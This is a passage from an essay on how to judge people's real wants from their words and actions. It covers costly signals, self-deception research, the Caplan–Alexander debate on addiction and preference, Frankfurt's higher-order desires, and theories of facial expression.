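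The friends can rely on enrolment as evidence because the class is a smaller burden for people who want to write than for everyone else. If the burden were 4 for everyone, all 100 people would enrol, and their friends would learn nothing from the Saturdays they gave up. If it were zero for people who want to write and 12 for everyone else, enrolment would separate the two groups just as well.

If the value of being believed rose from 10 to 15, people who don't want to write would gain 3 by enrolling, so they would enrol too. Enrolling would then no longer distinguish them from people who do want to write. Proving that someone has a goal therefore takes a greater sacrifice when people admire that goal more.

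Whether someone sends a costly signal also depends on their circumstances. Suppose 10 of the 30 people who want to write have two jobs, so the burden of giving up a Saturday is 12 for them as well. Only 20 people now enrol, and the friends can still believe all of them. But 10 of the 80 who stay at home also want to write, so the friends can't conclude from someone's absence that he doesn't.

### Getting caught

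Honest people lose a lot when they have to prove their sincerity through sacrifice. A penalty that falls only on liars would be better, and one often exists among people who meet repeatedly.

Suppose the novelist can claim the wish without giving anything up, but a false claim has a 25% chance of being discovered. If it is, nobody believes him on the next five occasions when being believed would be worth 10 each, so he loses 50. His expected loss from lying is 0.25 × 50 = 12.5, which is more than the 10 he gains. An honest man loses nothing unless his friends wrongly accuse him. The threat to his reputation deters lying about as well as the Saturday class does, without requiring anyone to attend a class.

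According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theories assume either that people can lie freely or that they can withhold information but not lie, although there is a continuum between the two. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began the study of information that people can withhold but not lie about. The novelist's finished chapters are an example. When his friends ask to see what he has written, he will show them if he has three chapters. He will also show them if he has two, because otherwise they will assume that he has one or none. The same reasoning applies if he has one, so he will refuse only if he has none. Real novelists may also refuse because they are shy about their drafts.

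However, nobody can observe a wish directly. Friends can check only the novelist's related claims, such as that he has written three chapters or will finish one by June. The fear of getting caught therefore does much more to keep specific claims honest than vague ones like "I've always wanted to write", which would be very hard to expose as a lie.

People may also be more honest because they want to persuade. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) let students choose between recording a video about a real news story and one about a story they had made up. When the researchers paid double for a false video, whether or not anyone believed it, 81% of students lied. When they paid only if the video convinced a viewer, again double for a false one, 33% lied.

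Gneezy and Serra-Garcia think this is because people overestimate how much more convincing the truth is. In another of their experiments, students made both kinds of video and expected viewers to believe 67% of the true ones and 51% of the false ones. Viewers actually believed 56% and 52%. But even by the students' own estimates, a false video that paid double would have earned about 50% more than a true one (2 × 51 = 102, compared with 67). A dislike of lying probably played a part as well, and may have been enough to keep many students honest once the need to persuade had made lying less profitable.

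### Convincing oneself first

The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976, in a foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, that people deceive themselves so that they don't give themselves away when they deceive others. Von Hippel and Trivers developed the theory more fully in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). They argue that self-deceivers avoid the cues that might expose a conscious liar, are spared the mental effort of lying, and may be punished less if others discover the truth. People who overrate themselves can also show more confidence than is warranted, which brings social advantages.

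Viewers in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's experiment could hardly tell liars from honest speakers, which is a problem for the first part of this theory. If lies are that hard to detect, liars have little need to deceive themselves. But the viewers were watching strangers for thirty seconds. The novelist's wife has had ten years and can ask questions, so she may be harder to fool.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) says philosophers disagree about almost every aspect of self-deception, including whether people do it intentionally. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier calls the concept misleading, because no part of a person deliberately fools another part. Von Hippel and Trivers's account does not require this, since a person can mislead himself just by stopping his enquiries at a convenient moment.

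In an experiment that Scientific American describes, Trivers, von Hippel and a colleague paid people to write persuasively about a man called Mark. The writers first watched videos of him, which they could stop at any time. Some saw him behave well at first, returning a wallet for example, and later punch a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. People whose task was to make Mark sound likeable stopped watching sooner if the good videos came first. They then liked him more, and other participants found their essays more convincing.

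Self-deception also makes costly signals less reliable. Suppose that 14 of the 70 people who don't want to write have convinced themselves that they do. They enrol in the Saturday class because they expect it to cost them 4, so only 30 of the 44 people in the class (68%) want to write. These 14 stop going once they find out that it costs them 12. Attendance in March therefore gives friends better evidence that someone wants to write than enrolment in September does.

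The economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler similarly argue in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018) that people hide selfish motives from themselves so that they can sincerely deny having them. On their account, people give to charity partly to look generous, and pay for medical care partly to show each other that they care. They compare the conscious mind to a press secretary, who defends the president's decisions without always knowing the reasons for them.

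If Hanson and Simler are right, people are often wrong about why they want things, as the shoppers in the stockings study were. But they may want what they say they want. For example, a woman who gives to a hospital partly to be admired still wants to give to it.

### Whether conviction persuades

*Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) reports the best test of Trivers's idea, a laboratory experiment in Munich. The researchers gave 288 people an intelligence test and placed them in groups of four. Half the people then learned that they could earn €15 in later interviews by convincing other participants, who would play employers, that they had done well on the test. The other half did not yet know about the interviews. Everyone then privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group, and the researchers rewarded accuracy.

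Since half the people in each group are in the top two, accurate estimates would average 50%. People who didn't know about the interviews averaged 57.8%, and people who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%. This difference of 4.2 percentage points is no longer statistically significant if we leave out one participant, who estimated a 5% chance. But when the researchers repeated this part of the experiment with 400 people, they found a larger difference of 6.4 points.

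They also tested whether confidence helps. Before the interviews, they gave each candidate a hint about his or her result. The hint was right three times out of four, so some people with poor results got good news and some with good results got bad news. In each interview, the candidate said one sentence, stating how likely he or she was to be in the top two. The employers earned more if they judged accurately.

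Among candidates with the same actual result, each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points. Roughly half of this effect came through the number the candidate stated, and the rest through other cues, such as face and manner.

But the advantage from self-deception would be small. If the prospect of persuading someone raises a person's confidence by 4.2 points, that should raise an employer's estimate by only about 1.3 points. The candidates' extra confidence in the interviews also came from a hint that was usually right, so confidence people have talked themselves into may not persuade employers as well.

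Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) similarly found that people who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could look for information about how they had done, they searched in ways that tended to produce good news, and the confidence they gained made them more persuasive.

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 people at international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, speakers already thought that facts that favoured their side were about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They also rated their side's chance of winning the same debate in other rooms about 6 points higher than their opponents did. A tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy made no clear difference. The effects were about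 a fifth as large as those in earlier laboratory studies, and the evidence that speakers who believed in their side scored better was weak.

None of this shows that people change their beliefs in order to persuade others. Mercier and the anthropologist Dan Sperber think self-persuasion is a by-product of arguing, because people who look for arguments for one side find more for that side and don't allow for how one-sided their search was. On average, the debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explained 44% of the change in the debaters' confidence in their side but only 14% of the change in their factual beliefs.

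In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) planned to separate the explanations by comparing people paid to persuade others with people paid only to summarise the arguments for one side. If both groups change their minds equally, the wish to persuade is probably not the cause. Zhang and Rand published *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* in 2025.

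It matters little to the novelist's friends which explanation is right. A man who has spent ten years telling people why he wants to write has had plenty of practice finding reasons and may well have convinced himself. If so, his sincerity is good evidence that he isn't lying, but much weaker evidence that he wants to write.

### Hidden motives and evolved functions

Hidden motives are easier to propose than to test. Simler and Hanson point to a large American experiment that began in the 1970s, in which people with free medical care used more of it than people who had to pay, but were not much healthier on average. This result makes sense if people use medicine partly to show that they care, but it makes just as much sense if patients are frightened and neither they nor their doctors know which treatments will help.

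Scientific American also reports a study in which von Hippel and others followed almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who were overconfident about their athletic ability became more popular, as the theory predicts, but those who were overconfident about their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest that teenage boys may care more about sport. That may be right, but a defender of the theory could explain almost any result this way.

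A better test is to change the social reward and see what else changes. The Munich researchers did this by telling only half of their participants about the interviews. The novelist's friends could watch what he does if he moves to a town where nobody cares about books. If he stops talking about his novel but still fills notebooks, he talked about it for the admiration and also wanted to write.

Even a correct evolutionary explanation would not reveal a person's motive. Parental love presumably evolved because it helped people's children survive and reproduce, but a father who sits up all night with a sick baby is not trying to spread his genes. Biologists call the evolutionary explanation "ultimate" and the explanation in terms of the father's mind and body "proximate", and both can be true.

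People may also pursue admired goals because their ancestors gained allies by doing so. Evolution could then have given people either a false belief that they have these goals, as Trivers's theory suggests, or a real desire for them. A real desire might be more convincing, since people act on their desires. So a man could want to write a novel for its own sake, even if such desires evolved only because they impressed others.

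### Claims that create the goal

A person can also come to want something because she has said she wants it. Suppose a woman tells her colleagues that she would love to run a marathon, mainly to impress one of them who runs. They promise £600 to a children's hospice if she finishes. Backing out would be embarrassing, so she trains, and by spring she is looking forward to the race. She didn't want to run a marathon when she said so, but her statement was still a good sign of what she would want by spring.

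In a 1959 experiment (included in a survey of earlier work by Schwardmann and colleagues), Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith asked people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, those paid $1 for this later rated the task 1.8 points higher than people who were paid nothing, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to say something false, whereas people paid $1 had no such excuse and so came to believe what they had said. Each group had only about 20 people, but people in the choice-blindness experiments also came to prefer faces they had been tricked into defending.

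The debaters' wishes changed much less than their beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues asked them to divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. After an hour of debate, the two sides' choices differed by only a fifth of a step on a nine-step scale. Perhaps this is because the debaters had not chosen their side, would soon be arguing about something else, and would not be held to what they had said.

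The marathon runner's colleagues will pay only if she finishes, but the novelist's friends already admire him for a book he hasn't started. Based on the evidence Sheeran and Webb cite, their admiration may make him less likely to write it. If they want him to write it, they could hold back some of their admiration until he has written the first chapter.

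## Which is the real preference when words and actions conflict

A man drinks so heavily that his wife leaves him and takes the children. He says he was a fool and would do anything to have them back, but he keeps drinking. People who judge by his words will say that he wants his family and can't stop drinking, while those who judge by his actions will say that he wants to drink and can't admit it.

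The economist Bryan Caplan thinks actions show the real preference. *The Economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) starts from the distinction economists make between constraints and preferences. Someone who doesn't buy a Ferrari because he can't afford one faces a constraint, while someone who could afford one but would rather have other things is acting on a preference. Caplan treats physical illness as a constraint, since a man with flu can't walk as far or as fast as usual. He argues that heavy drinking is an unusually strong preference for alcohol over other things, such as a career or a family.

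For doubtful cases he proposes the "Gun-to-the-Head Test", which asks whether a big enough incentive would change what the person does. A gun can't make a paralysed man walk, but it could make a drinker put down his glass. Caplan's main target is psychiatry, which he thinks mistakes odd preferences for diseases. But his argument also implies that the drinker's regret tells us very little:

1. If someone held a gun to the man's head, he would stop drinking.
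2. So he is able to stop.
3. He is able to stop and doesn't, so he prefers drinking to having his family.
4. So his regret doesn't show what he wants. He expresses it because people expect it and will treat him less harshly if he does.

### Whether the gun would work

Nobody runs this experiment, so Caplan relies on evidence from milder incentives. He cites research showing that people use fewer hard drugs when prices rise, and that many heavy users of alcohol and drugs will stop altogether for a moderate payment. On some psychiatric wards, patients can earn tokens for good behaviour and exchange them for snacks or magazines. These patients wash more, threaten other people less, and even talk less about their delusions.

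If a price rise takes a man from ten drinks a day to seven, it shows only that he can manage on seven. Payments for not drinking are better evidence that drinkers can stop, although stopping while someone pays is easier than stopping for good. Still, a gun is a much bigger incentive than a few dollars, so most drinkers would probably stop if threatened with one, at least for an evening.

Caplan's claim is less convincing for other conditions. In *The Depression Preference*, a 2019 post for the economics site Econlib, he argues that symptoms of mental illness often respond to incentives instantly. He notes that a wife can sensibly threaten to leave her husband unless he stops drinking right now, but not unless he stops being diabetic right now. A reader who had worked in a psychiatric hospital replied with the case of a seriously depressed patient who wanted to go home. The doctor promised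 to agree once the patient could have a conversation without crying, but it took several more days before the patient could talk for 15 minutes without doing so. The patient had a strong incentive to stop crying but couldn't respond to it immediately.

Failing the test also doesn't prove that a person was unable to change his behaviour. Caplan admits in a note that someone who could change might still choose death.

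### Coughing at gunpoint

If a man would stop drinking at gunpoint, that shows only that he can stop under that threat. Caplan's argument depends on him also being able to stop in everyday life.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, has argued with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, Alexander (2020) points out that Caplan's test would count many other things as preferences. He once had a form of shingles that causes severe itching without a rash, and he scratched himself an embarrassing amount, but at gunpoint he would have sat on his hands. He thinks that under the same threat he could also keep himself from coughing during a chest infection, and that someone with a migraine would go and stand in a bright, noisy room. By Caplan's test, coughing is therefore a preference, and a chest infection is just a change in preference.

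Earlier that month, Caplan had defended his test against a similar objection about flu. He said that flu reduces both the weight he can lift and his desire to lift it, so it constrains him as well as changing his preferences. Alexander replied that people mind flu because they feel too ill to work, not because it affects their weightlifting, and that most of them could work if their lives depended on it. Three years later, in *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander complained that Caplan had still not addressed the migraine.

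When a man with a cold coughs through a concert, nobody concludes that he prefers coughing to listening to the music, or that his apology afterwards is insincere. Caplan could reasonably say that the man chooses to cough but doesn't choose the tickle in his throat. But then he should say the same about the drinker, who can choose whether to drink but not whether to crave alcohol.

Ability also comes in degrees. Alexander imagines that he usually gets tired and stops after running 5 km. When a demon threatens to kill him, he manages 6 km, and then 7. To save his family and win a million dollars, he can drag himself another 100 metres before collapsing. Exhaustion stopped him at both 5 km and 7.1 km, but by 7.1 km it had become too great for any incentive to overcome. If only the impossible counts as a constraint, though, he merely preferred to stop at every point up to 7.1 km and then suddenly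 became unable to go on.

Alexander describes ordinary decisions in a similar way. He borrows a model from research on lampreys, in which parts of the brain propose different plans, such as hunting or hiding under a rock, and the plan with the strongest signal wins. He doesn't claim that human brains work exactly like this. In his example, an imaginary drinker's wish to stay sober and look after his family starts with a strength of 100, and his urge to drink with a strength of 200:

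| What happens | Staying sober | Drinking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 200 | He drinks |
| He takes naltrexone, a drug for alcoholism, and joins Alcoholics Anonymous | 120 | 180 | He drinks |
| He sees a therapist, his boss threatens to fire him, he stakes $20,000 on staying sober, and he reads a book about self-control | 190 | 180 | He stays sober |
| A friend dies, and he stops going to meetings | 170 | 200 | He drinks |

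A threat of death would add thousands to the sober side, so it would keep him sober in every row. We can learn almost nothing from that about what he will do without a threat.

The table also shows that "actions speak louder than words" can be difficult advice to follow. In the second row, the man is drinking, but he is also taking a drug to help him stop and spending his evenings at meetings. His actions conflict with each other as well as with his words, and anyone who counts only the drinking ignores much of his behaviour.

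### Resisting 99 times out of 100

Alexander's model still assumes that people do whatever they are most strongly moved to do. Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, rejects this assumption. On his account, habits, cravings and stray thoughts lead to action unless the person suppresses them. People do not always manage to suppress them, so they sometimes act on an impulse other than the one they most want to act on.

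Psychologists study this kind of control with simple tasks. In one, people see the word "red" in blue ink and have to suppress their tendency to read the word so they can name the ink colour. In another, they press a button for every letter except X. About nine letters in ten are not X, so people get into the habit of pressing and have to stop themselves when an X appears. If they press the button anyway, that doesn't show they wanted to get the answer wrong.

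Sripada accepts that a person with obsessive-compulsive disorder who washes his hands dozens of times a day would stop at once if somebody threatened to shoot him. Any single urge to wash is fairly easy to resist, but such urges can come dozens or hundreds of times a day, for years. Resisting them is unpleasant and uses the same mental capacities that people need for planning and solving problems, so the total burden eventually becomes too great.

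Simple arithmetic shows how good control can still produce regular failures. Suppose a drinker resists each urge 99% of the time, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that he gives in at least once in n urges is

P(at least one lapse) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

Suppose a man who wants to stop drinking has a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independent of the others. Over 100 urges, he has about a 63% chance of giving in at least once. If he has ten urges a day, he has about a 90% chance of getting through a given day without a drink, but only about a 5% chance of getting through a month. To have a 90% chance of resisting all 100 urges, he would need to resist each one about 99.9% of the time.

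Real urges aren't independent, because a bad week makes all of them harder to resist, and one drink may make the next harder to refuse. But the calculation shows why a man who could resist any one of this month's urges may still be very unlikely to resist them all. The test with the gun covers only one evening, when he is trying as hard as he can.

Caplan could reply that people weigh the effort of resisting like anything else when they decide what to do. If a man gives in because he is tired of fighting the urge, he has decided that sobriety isn't worth the effort, and economists would call that a preference. This is a good reply to Sripada's account of obsessive-compulsive disorder, which depends on resistance being exhausting. It works less well against Sripada's account of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in which distractions aren't especially exhausting to resist, but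 more of them get through. When a student's mind wanders during a lecture, his attention has usually gone before he decides whether the lecture is worth the effort.

A drinker may argue with himself for an hour and then give in, or he may find that he has poured a drink without thinking. Caplan's inference from what people do to what they prefer is much weaker in the second case.

### What the regret shows

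The argument also uses "prefers" in two senses. Judged by his pattern of choices, the man clearly prefers drinking, and the gun example isn't needed to show it. But he can still sincerely judge that having his family would be better. Caplan can infer insincerity from the drinking only by switching from one sense to the other.

Caplan is right that the man has a reason to express regret whether or not he feels it. But as with the novelist, a motive isn't enough to make the statement worthless. Caplan describes hard-core addicts who only want to be left alone. If such people openly say they don't want to change, then expressing regret does distinguish some drinkers from others. If they hide it, Caplan can only be inferring what they want from their drug use, which assumes what his argument is supposed to prove.

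Alexander's *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*, the 2015 essay that began their debate, gives an example that is hard to explain as pretense. A man hits bottom, stops drinking and joins Alcoholics Anonymous. He goes to meetings three times a week for three years, then has a terrible day and gets drunk. Afterwards he is so ashamed that he tries to kill himself, and when he recovers, he returns to the meetings. If he was only pretending to want sobriety, he attended more than 450 meetings to excuse one night of drinking that probably nobody would have blamed him for. Limited control explains his behavior much better, since if he felt ten urges a day, he had resisted almost 11,000 before he gave in.

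One of Caplan's replies is that people say "I can't come to your party" when they mean that they don't want to, and they hardly notice that it isn't true. Drinkers who say they have a disease may be doing the same. This plausibly explains "I can't stop", but it works less well for "I wish I could stop", because a drinker can exaggerate his helplessness and still be telling the truth about his wish.

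Caplan also observes that few people use StickK, a website where users can pledge money that they lose if they break a promise to themselves. He thinks the site would be hugely popular if people really struggled with self-control. This is a fair point, because the site gives a man who wants to quit drinking an easy way to commit himself. But the same urge that keeps him from staying sober could also keep him from signing up. He may also have tried such pledges before and lost his money.

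Some drinkers also say that they don't want help. Alexander suspects that many of them expect help to mean losing alcohol and getting nothing in return. Someone who drinks to forget a trauma might eagerly accept another way to forget it. Drinkers who say "I don't want help", like the novelist who says "I want to write", don't specify the alternative.

In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan concedes that many alcoholics would probably press a button to get rid of their craving. He calls this a meta-preference, meaning a preference about which preferences to have, and says that he neglected it in 2006. If he is right, an alcoholic who says he wishes he didn't want to drink may be telling the truth. But Caplan maintains that the wish doesn't count for much, because "you still are the preferences you really have."

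### The same facts under two descriptions

Alexander argued in 2009 that this sort of dispute is largely about words. He compared two theories of people who say they want to study and then spend the evening online. On the naive theory, they really want to study, but something in them keeps stopping them. On the cynical theory, they really want to be online and say otherwise to look good.

If the cynic thinks that people who procrastinate are consciously lying about wanting to study, the cynical and naive theories make different predictions. A liar would have no reason to fight procrastination in private, as Alexander did. But most cynics and many supporters of the naive theory accept that people deceive themselves. Both sides can then agree that the conscious mind sincerely wants to study, that unconscious processes lead the person to do something else, and that the conscious wish makes a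 good impression on other people. According to Alexander, they then disagree only about which part of the mind deserves our sympathy and deserves to be called the person's real preference.

The choice of name can still affect how people treat each other. Alexander gives the example of a rich environmentalist who wants higher taxes to pay for conservation but can't bring herself to give up her big car. On the cynical theory, she is a hypocrite who wants other people to make sacrifices, but on the naive theory, she may want a petrol tax partly because it would help her do what she already thinks is right.

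Alexander goes a little too far in treating the theories as equivalent, because they can also imply different causes. As with the novelist, a change of audience could help to tell them apart. If the drinker moved to a place where nobody objected to drinking, regret that existed only for its effect on others should gradually fade, even if it was sincere, but regret at losing his children should last.

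What people need to know about him also depends on what they are deciding. His ex-wife, deciding whether to leave the children with him on Saturday, should pay more attention to how often he has been drunk on Saturdays than to how sorry he is. For a doctor deciding whether to offer him naltrexone, it matters more whether he wants to lose the craving. The doctor would be wrong to refuse because the man "really" prefers to drink, but it would be a worse mistake for his ex-wife to trust him with the children because he "really" prefers to be sober.

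Alexander himself sided with the conscious mind, because it can reason, care about morality and feel. Not everyone accepted this.

### Wei Dai's master and slave

The computer engineer Wei Dai made the problem more precise in *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences* (2009) by describing a simple imaginary agent with two parts. The master represents the unconscious parts of the mind and wants health, sex, status and power. The slave represents the conscious parts and wants pleasure, freedom from pain, and anything else the master has made it want. The slave controls everything the agent says and does but normally doesn't know that the master exists.

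The master can influence the slave by giving it pleasure or pain, or by changing its goals. For example, it might make the slave fall in love with number theory because mathematicians have status. The slave would then sincerely say that it loves mathematics for its own sake and doesn't care about status. If politics later offered more power, the slave might suddenly decide that mathematics is a waste of time, without knowing why it had changed its mind.

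The model might explain the novelist. He may love novels because an unconscious process has detected that people admire novelists, and he might lose interest if they began to admire chefs instead. The model is less useful for understanding the drinker, because Wei Dai left out weakness of will. The slave in his model never acts against its own judgment about what it should do.

Wei Dai asked whose preferences someone should look for in such an agent, and considered three answers:

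- The agent as a whole. The master's goals are then the real ones, and the slave's love of mathematics is only a means to status.
- The slave alone. It is the conscious part, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. But its goals keep changing, so the answer depends on when somebody asks.
- A compromise between the two, as if they were separate people.

The master's goals are hard to treat as the real ones because they don't sound much like anybody's preferences. The number theorist might be horrified if someone offered her twice the status for giving up mathematics.

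Wei Dai thought the compromise was closest to Robin Hanson's view, although he wasn't sure he understood the reasons for it. In *To What Degree Do We Have Goals?* (2011), Alexander recalls that Hanson objected to his bias against the unconscious mind and thought it fairer to negotiate between conscious and unconscious interests. This is a natural idea for an economist, because two parties who can each spoil the other's plans can usually both do better by making a deal. A dieter who forbids herself all sweets may end up eating a whole cake, whereas one who allows herself dessert twice a week may lose more weight and also enjoy the desserts.

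Alexander was not persuaded. He argued that people can negotiate only with something that understands what a deal is, and that nobody tries to negotiate with a tornado, even if both sides would benefit. In his view, the unconscious mind can't make or keep promises.

This objection works against bargaining, but not against the dieter's plan. She can allow for her hunger when she decides what to eat without expecting it to keep an agreement or thinking that it deserves anything. Hanson's position is more than good planning only if her wish for dessert counts for something in its own right, even on days when she would rather not have that wish. It probably does, since she is the one who enjoys the dessert. It is much less clear that an unconscious drive for status, which she doesn't know about and wouldn't approve of, has the same claim.

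### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a different answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He focused on whether a person wants to have a desire, more than on whether the desire is conscious. Wanting a drink is a first-order desire, while wanting to be free of that desire is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about a desire.

Frankfurt thought that people also care which of their desires they act on. He imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move you to act.

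He then compared three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always loses. The willing addict is glad to be addicted, and if his craving weakened, he would try to restore it. The third, whom Frankfurt called a "wanton", has conflicting desires but doesn't care which one he acts on. All three could take the same amount of the same drug, so no one could tell them apart by how much they took.

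According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to stop and can meaningfully say that the force that makes him take the drug is not his own. If the drinker is like this, he is reporting which desire he identifies with when he expresses regret, and his drinking doesn't refute that report. Caplan's hard-core addict is more like the willing addict or the wanton.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and being second-order gives it no special authority to represent the person. Suppose a woman brought up to think rest is lazy wants a nap, wishes she didn't, and also wishes she could stop disapproving of naps. Her second-order desire is against the nap, and her third-order desire is against her second-order one. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to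 one of her desires. But people can also be decisive because they have stopped thinking about the conflict. Watson looked instead at what a person judges to be good, the third sense of "preference" from earlier.

Alexander's 2020 essay has a simpler version of Frankfurt's distinction. He calls desires that people want to have "goals" and those they would rather not have "urges". He asks Caplan to imagine a machine that gives him an almost irresistible urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan doesn't enjoy it or think it reasonable, but he does it so often that he loses his job and his friends. He would surely want to destroy the machine, and it would be odd to tell him that he prefers slapping himself. The LessWrong post *Urges vs. Goals* raises a similar question about Joe, a student who is proud of how hard he works but spends much of his study time doodling and looking out of the window.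 It would be hasty to conclude that he doesn't care about his future.

### Two buttons

In 2011, Alexander suggested asking about two imaginary buttons to find out whether a desire is a goal or an urge. The first gives the person what they want without any effort, which tests whether they want the thing itself but are put off by what it takes to get it. The second removes the desire, which tests whether they are glad to have the desire.

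A dieter who wants a cookie would probably press a button to get one, since that is hardly different from reaching into the jar. But she would also press a button to stop wanting cookies, because that would make her life easier, so her desire is an urge. A man who says he wants to be an astronaut but has never studied for it or applied would press a button to become one without hesitation. He wouldn't press a button to stop wanting it, because he would be sad to lose his dream. He does want to go to space and is happy to want it, but he doesn't want it enough to spend ten years trying.

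There are two other possible combinations of answers:

| | Would remove the desire | Would keep the desire |
|---|---|---|
| **Would take the thing** | The dieter who wants a cookie | The would-be astronaut |
| **Would refuse the thing** | A former gambler who still longs for the casino but would turn down a free night there | A man who loves to talk about sailing round the world but would turn down a boat and a crew |

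The would-be sailor is closest to what people usually mean by a goal that is only for show. He might want the dream, or the admiration it brings, more than the voyage. Neither he nor the would-be astronaut has achieved anything, so his friends can't tell the two apart by their achievements.

The result depends on what the button does. The novelist might press a button that gave him a finished novel with his name on it, but refuse one that made him spend his evenings writing. If he would also refuse a finished novel that nobody would know was his, that suggests he wants to be known as a novelist. Timing matters too, since the drinker may be more willing to remove his craving the morning after than in the evening with a glass in his hand.

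However, the buttons give other people little evidence of what someone wants, because nobody can actually press them and the answers are just more self-reports. A drinker who expresses regret to win sympathy will also claim, for the same reason, that he would press the button to stop craving alcohol. Caplan's bet that many alcoholics would press it is only a guess, and so is the opposite view. People are often wrong about what they would pay for a jar of honey, and they have much less experience of deleting their own desires. The tests are probably more useful to someone asking himself in private, because he has less reason to pretend, although he can still deceive himself.

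Some real things work a little like the second button. Alexander says he had caffeine before writing his essay because he felt an urge to go back to bed and didn't want to follow it. Naltrexone won't remove a man's craving altogether, but taking it every day when nobody is checking is better evidence that he wants to lose the craving than saying he would press the button. A man who refuses naltrexone may still want to lose his craving, since he might be worried about side effects or have already tried it without success.

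A harder problem is that people may endorse or reject a desire only because others approve or disapprove of it. Caplan bets that most gay people in the intolerant world of 1960 would have pressed a button to become straight, and that many gay teenagers still would today. Alexander accepts that this is awkward for him. If a gay man in a strict religious community has strong desires he wishes he didn't have, Alexander's definition classes them as urges. But it would be strange to conclude that his attraction to men is weaker evidence of what he wants than his wish to be rid of it.

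One of Caplan's readers suggested a variation in which the same man moves to an island where everybody accepts gay people. He would happily stay gay there, so he objects to how others treat him, not to the desire itself. The drinker might well still press the button on an island where nobody minded drinking, because he would still have lost his wife and children.

This variation doesn't settle every case. A devout man may say he would reject his desire on any island, because he cares what God thinks and not what his neighbours think. He may be right, or he may have absorbed his neighbours' opinion so thoroughly that he would take it with him. He can find out only by living among people who disagree with his old neighbours, and even then he might change his mind because of the new ones.

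## What a face shows about an emotion

A friend asks the novelist how chapter one is going. He lowers his brows and tightens his lips, and she concludes that her question has angered him. She may be right, but he could also be trying to remember the chapter, or have indigestion. She needs to know whether he is angry before she can work out what his anger shows about what he wants.

To decide how far to trust his scowl, she needs to know how often a scowling person is angry. It is easy to confuse this with how often an angry person scowls, but the two can be very different. Suppose that colleagues observe Anna and Ben at 1,000 moments each, and that both are angry at 100 of them:

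| | Angry, scowling | Angry, not scowling | Not angry, scowling | Not angry, not scowling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 25 | 75 | 5 | 895 |
| Ben | 90 | 10 | 270 | 630 |

Anna scowls only 25% of the time when she is angry, but 25 of her 30 scowls (83%) happen when she is angry. Ben scowls 90% of the time when he is angry, but he also scowls when he concentrates, so only 90 of his 360 scowls (25%) happen when he is angry. Anna is 45 times as likely to scowl when she is angry as when she is not, compared with 3 times for Ben.

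Anna is also more likely than Ben to be angry when they aren't scowling. The chance is about 8% for her, hardly less than the 10% her colleagues would have assumed without looking, and under 2% for him.

### Three views of the face

Psychologists have three main accounts of why people make such faces. The best known is basic emotion theory, which Paul Ekman developed from an idea of Darwin's. According to *From seeing to showing*, Darwin regarded facial expressions as an adaptation for social communication, and Ekman argued that people everywhere can recognise the faces of happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. On this theory, each of these emotions has a typical face, which for anger is furrowed brows, wide eyes and tightened lips. Supporters of the theory don't expect every angry person to look like this, since people sometimes suppress or disguise what they feel.

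Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks that "anger" names a varied group of episodes, and that people move their faces in whatever way suits the situation. An angry man might scowl at his brother, smile at his boss and laugh at a parking ticket. In her view, the smile and the laugh are as much a part of anger as the scowl, and don't conceal a truer expression.

Alan Fridlund and Carlos Crivelli hold the behavioural ecology view, in which facial expressions are tools for influencing other people. A scowl warns someone to back off, and a smile invites them to come closer or stay friendly. These expressions are signals in the sense used earlier, whatever the person feels.

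*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment by the psychologist Pamela Cole that helps to show how the views differ. Cole promised young children a gift and gave them a beautifully wrapped parcel with something disappointing inside, such as a broken pair of cheap sunglasses. While the smiling adult who had given them the parcel was still in front of them, the children smiled and said thank you, though many looked at the floor and slumped their shoulders.

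On Ekman's view, the child has learned to hide a disappointed face behind a smile. If she opened the parcel alone, she would have nobody to be polite to, so the disappointment should show if she felt it strongly enough. On Fridlund and Crivelli's view, she smiles to stay on good terms with the adult, and the smile hides no other face. If she were alone, she would have little reason to make any face at all. Barrett's view doesn't predict a single face for the child alone. She might frown, laugh at how bad the present is, or stare at the sunglasses while she works out how to mend them. This is plausible, but it makes the view hard to refute unless somebody says in advance which situations should produce which faces.

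Fridlund argues that people who make faces when they are alone often have an audience in mind. In an experiment he published in 1991, people watching a pleasant film smiled more if they believed that a friend was watching it in another room than if they were just alone, but they did not report feeling happier. This is better evidence than assuming an imagined audience after seeing someone smile, because Fridlund controlled what people believed about the friend.

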